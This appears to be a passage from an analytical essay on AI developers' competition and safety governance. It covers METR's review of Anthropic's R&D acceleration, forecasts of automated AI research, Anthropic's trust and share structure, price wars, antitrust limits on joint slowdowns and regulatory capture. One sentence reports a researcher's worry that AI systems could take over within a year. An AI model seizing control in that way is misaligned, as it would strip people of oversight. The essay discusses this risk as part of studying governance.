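Outsiders can do some of this work. AISI could test Mythos Preview's hacking skills without building a rival model. METR had much deeper access to Anthropic between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

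METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. So a group that trains no frontier models could question a leading developer's judgment of its own models.

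This access has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but other researchers can't check the redacted evidence or build on it. Reviewing a company's data is also not the same as training a frontier model several different ways to find out what causes a fault.

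Researchers can run such training experiments on open-weight models, which are usually some months behind the frontier. These models are probably good enough for developing many methods, such as monitoring AI agents for misuse, but they don't help with a danger that has so far appeared only in the newest models. If developers stop releasing their strongest models, paid access will be less useful too, and outsiders will depend more on arrangements like METR's.

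Safety research is therefore a reason to have a frontier model, but not necessarily to have a lead. The leader may discover a new danger some weeks or months before other developers do, but they benefit only if the leader tells them.

### Using AI to build better AI

A small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer with the better model would improve its next model faster. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

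A developer's lead in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, one month behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, that month contains ten months' worth of progress at the old rate. The leader's model is then much further ahead, even though the rival will still match that model a month later. The gap in time grows only if the leader has an advantage the rival lacks, such as more computing capacity, and shrinks if the rival can copy the leader's methods.

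Faster research might also make a short lead more useful for safety. If AI made the six-month safety task six times faster, it would fit into one month. But people would still have to judge the results, and they may not be able to do that six times faster.

#### Is research speeding up?

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI-driven research central to the business plan. But a prospectus is a poor guide to how soon AI-driven research will arrive, because the company wants investors to see its potential.

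METR's assessment is better evidence. Its evaluators estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

It is less certain that Anthropic is pulling away from everyone else. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's index of general ability have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. If both figures are right, Anthropic gains about six months of old-rate progress on the industry trend each year. But METR notes that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement. Anthropic's public models have not pulled away, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came close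 to Fable 5 on a programming test within about three months. Any growing lead would have to be in its unreleased models.

Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing and organizational investment.

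In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That could be true even if the overall rate of progress has stayed the same, because AI may be doing more of the research while further improvements become harder to find. In that case, a developer would need AI-driven research to keep up, but would not necessarily gain a growing lead from it.

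#### When might AI take over the research?

Forecasters' AI timelines differ by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

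Their forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, they had much less reason to move the forecast. Members of the same group have also overestimated progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

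Paul Christiano, who studies AI alignment, is even more worried. He thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take much longer. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that self-reinforcing progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

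### What the timing changes

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a developer with many large customers now could probably keep much of their business until then, because its switching costs and contracts would only need to hold them for a short time. But a one-month lead would represent more progress, and the first company to automate its research might pull far ahead before its rivals' customers had finished testing a replacement. Customer loyalty would therefore be a poorer substitute for a capability lead than it would be on a longer timeline.

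If Erdil's median estimate is right, developers have about 14 years. Today's switching costs would wear off long before then, and a company would have to compete for its customers again with many later models. A lead of a few months would also matter less, because it could change hands many times while legislatures wrote rules and competitors copied good practices. A company that stayed near the frontier and earned enough to keep lobbying and writing standards might have more influence than one that led occasionally.

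A developer that expects the shorter timeline has a strong reason to race, but it also has more to gain from a rule that binds everyone. If Anthropic has a one-month lead and is the only company to observe a 14-day wait, it could lose up to half of that lead. Under the law Amodei proposes, every frontier developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to build the next one, so Anthropic could stay ahead while progress slowed. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which is longer than the lead CA23 expects Anthropic to have.

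## What could stop a company from using its market position for safety?

Suppose a developer's customers would stay for years even if rivals matched its models. It could use that security to hold back a risky model, turn away dangerous business or pay for research its customers don't value. But its investors might object, and its managers might prefer to grow. If it asked rivals to make the same sacrifices, any agreement between them could break competition law.

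### Do only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier?

Some critics of AI companies argue that no developer can put safety before profit for long, whatever its leaders believe. Only large technology companies and other big investors can afford to fund frontier models, and they won't finance a model that the developer might refuse to sell. If one developer does put safety first, investors can back a less cautious one, which then pulls ahead. According to this argument, every company left at the frontier maximizes profit like an ordinary business and keeps its safety policies only while they cost it little money.

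The usual example is OpenAI's crisis in 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to fire him but couldn't run the company without its staff and investors. It is less clear that profit defeated safety, because an independent review found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not over safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

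Anthropic's record fits the argument less well. The company refused the Pentagon's terms and warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It still raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares also rose when Amodei announced the six-week training delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although investors might not accept a longer one.

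A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. A developer has to earn enough to keep raising money, but it doesn't have to earn as much as it can. It can sacrifice more when it is growing fast than when growth slows. Anthropic has accepted lost contracts and short delays, but it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Such a pause could have stopped its growth.

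Anthropic's share sale also removed a little of its suppliers' leverage. In November, Google bought $10 billion of shares, which counted toward the $20 billion in conditional financing it had offered. The chipmaker AMD bought $2.5 billion, half of what it had agreed to invest as Anthropic received and installed its chips. That money no longer depends on future targets. The suppliers still have contractual rights over the rest of the financing and over unpaid rent. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

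### What a price war leaves for safety

Suppose a developer sells $100 worth of AI services and spends $89 providing them. Its profit is $11, about the same margin as the 11% that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026 on an "adjusted" basis, which leaves out some costs. (With every cost included, Anthropic made an operating loss.) Of the $89, $5 pays for safety work that neither customers nor the law require. A rival has the same costs except for that $5. If both must cut prices and customers use no more than before, their profits are:

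| Price cut | Developer that does the safety work | Rival that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11 | $16 |
| 10% | $1 | $6 |
| 15% | −$4 | $1 |

After a 15% cut, the careful developer would have to drop most of its extra safety work to break even. Cheaper computing would help the developer and its rival equally.

A developer with enough cash can keep paying for safety work while it loses money. Anthropic's November share sales, including a private sale to suppliers, left it with about $117 billion after fees. If revenue continued at the third quarter's pace, spending 5% of it on safety work would come to about $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic's computing bills are far larger and must be paid first. Even so, a price war would not force it to abandon safety work right away, and the people who control the company would decide whether to continue.

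### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may lawfully choose a safer course that earns less, but the law doesn't tell them how much profit to give up. That depends on who chooses the directors, and Anthropic divides this power among several groups:

| Group | What it controls | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Has no role in daily management or strategy |
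| Seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, which elect the other three directors | Can't choose the trust's four directors |
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | The founders can outvote them |
| Employees | Votes on a few special matters | No say in most decisions |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | No general votes | Keep rights under their contracts |

Anthropic's founders vote as a block through a single share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, and the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust has no expiry date, and its trustees appoint their own successors.

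This structure works best if the founders want to be cautious and investors don't. Shareholders can complain or sell, but they can't replace the board. A falling share price would still hurt Anthropic, because it pays some of its staff in shares and may need to sell more.

The trustees' oversight works less well if the founders are the ones taking the risk. Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the prospectus denies the trustees any part in day-to-day management, so they couldn't forbid the release themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect, who could then outvote the others. Even the board's role is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit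 requirement for such decisions to go to the board.

The founders could also overrule the trust if the employees joined them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Employees might side with the trustees in a safety dispute, but many own shares that could lose value if a release were cancelled, and at OpenAI the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

Investors used to have more power over the trust. Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders override it, with the required majority increasing over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). An earlier charter set one threshold at 85% of the votes, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can't form a majority without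 them.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thought the investors' override was a strength. He and Idan Reiter studied the three companies known to have given "mission guardians" power over investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided not to renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The parent company, Unilever, overruled them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's trustees would avoid such a defeat by backing off when investors strongly objected. If he is right, the old trust was stable because its trustees couldn't demand much. Under the new arrangement, the trustees have less to fear from outside investors and more to fear from the founders.

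The trustees' expertise also matters. In October, they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to governance but not to AI safety. They might reliably stop fraud or reckless spending but still find it hard to contradict Anthropic's scientists about a model's dangers.

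### How OpenAI and Google compare

On paper, OpenAI's overseers have stronger powers than Anthropic's trust. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, whereas Anthropic's trust cannot directly halt a release.

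However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling themselves. Two people with safety roles are more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, attends the company's board meetings but can't vote. Even so, Jesse Fried doubts that the new arrangement constrains the company any more than the old one did in 2023. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee would have to intervene to stop the release.

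Google has no comparable trust or foundation. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, negotiated for years for more independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation whose two founders have long held most of the votes through special shares. They could put safety before profit without fear of being voted out, and Google's advertising income would let the company afford it. But nobody at Alphabet has a specific legal duty to make them do so.

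### Has Anthropic used its position well?

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), objected that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which led the campaign.

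The signatories disagree about what should happen instead. They include Nobel and Turing Award winners and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance faster (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but it is weaker evidence that the company should slow down, since some signatories don't want anyone to slow down.

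Nate Soares makes a more specific complaint about candor. In September, journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately.

Soares's complaint matters here because speaking plainly is one of the easiest ways for a company to use its position. The chief executive of a large, successful developer gets attention that an outside critic doesn't, and he can warn the public without a capability lead or his rivals' consent. A blunt answer might have frightened customers and investors two months before the share sale, but Anthropic could have withstood that.

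An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company is still pursuing its Race to the Top. In his September essay, Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. In November, he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He didn't say what evidence would convince him, so outsiders can't hold him to it.

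*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make its models more capable. That is about 2% of its more than 5,000 employees, but such specialists are scarce, and a company that cared only about growth would have kept them on capability work.

Anthropic's largest gift does less to slow the race. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. They were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. These donations could do a great deal of good, but they will be worth more if Anthropic grows, which gives people who care about the public another reason to want it to grow.

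### What rivals may agree to do

A developer acting alone can usually refuse a customer, delay a model or write strict terms of use without breaking the law. But a dominant company can get into legal trouble, as Apple did, if its rules favor its own products.

Joint action is riskier because the main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release better models later is much like an agreement to produce less, because customers wait for something competition would have given them sooner. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected American engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

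This suspicion has some basis in history. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without a trial. An agreement to slow technical progress can easily harm the public, and a court may find it hard to tell a responsible agreement from a selfish one.

This became a practical problem after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all backed slower AI development in September 2026. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

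The subscribers need to show that the companies made a deal, and American courts usually want more evidence of one than similar public statements, such as a company agreeing with a rival's essay. They also need to show harm, but there is little sign that any company slowed down because of the September call. The suit would be stronger if the companies had done what they recommended.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk about safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. Developers probably face little legal risk if they share research on preventing misuse or agree on how to test a model. They would have far more reason to want a waiver before agreeing to delay training a larger model.

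Experts were still debating an antitrust exemption in November. Most of the specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance would tell companies which agreements the government doesn't intend to challenge, but private plaintiffs like the subscribers could still sue for three times their losses. A formal exemption could protect companies from both government and private lawsuits, but companies might also use it to hide an agreement on prices or customers.

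Antitrust risk is greatest for the agreements that would slow the AI race most. This risk also gives developers a reason to seek legislation, because competitors can lawfully lobby Congress together for a rule that would be illegal for them to agree on among themselves.

### Why a law can outlast a promise

A voluntary safety rule lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that employees told one critic that Anthropic's safety framework bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast to resist the sirens. But Anthropic had imposed those constraints on itself, and it later removed them.

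A law requiring safety work would bind rivals as well as the developer that promised to do it. In the price war example, the careful developer lost $4 while its rival made $1. If both had to do the $5 of safety work, both would lose $4 at that price, so neither could charge so little for long. The careful developer could then keep doing its safety work without losing customers to a rival that skipped it. A law would also still apply after Anthropic's founders had left or its trustees had changed their minds.

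Regulation needs penalties to be effective. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes Amodei for comparing outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank regulators, because banks obey regulators who can punish them. Existing state laws pose little threat to the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would be much stronger, since it would let the government block a model's training or release if safety hadn't kept up with the model's abilities.

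Legislators can repeal laws, officials may not enforce them, and an American law doesn't bind a Chinese developer working in China. A law can also preserve a weak standard. California's law penalizes companies for breaking their published promises, which gives them a reason to promise less.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulators so much that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan (*AI leaders beg*, 2026). Trent makes a similar charge about the September call, writing that talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

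The objection has a sound economic basis. Suppose a law required testing and audits that cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's pace, but 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. The law could protect large developers from new competitors even if every test were useful. New York reduces this problem by applying its rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

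Influence over the details of a safety standard can matter more to a company than the cost of meeting it. A company that writes the first draft will naturally choose tests it knows it can pass. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on everyone's pace could help Anthropic stay ahead.

But the charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Some terms of Anthropic's October draft bill would have made things easier for the company, such as not requiring evaluators to be licensed. Amodei's November essay instead calls for testing by government agencies or by organizations they license. He also proposes a 60-to-90-day wait, which would hurt the leading developers most because companies further behind could use the time to catch up.

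A rule can serve both the company that proposes it and the public, as Chrome's push for encrypted websites probably did. Legislators could guard against regulatory capture by asking independent experts what a rule would achieve if someone else had proposed it, and by consulting the smaller developers who would have to obey it. Legislators would still need information from the frontier companies, which know the most about their own unreleased models and have the most to gain from influencing how lawmakers understand them.
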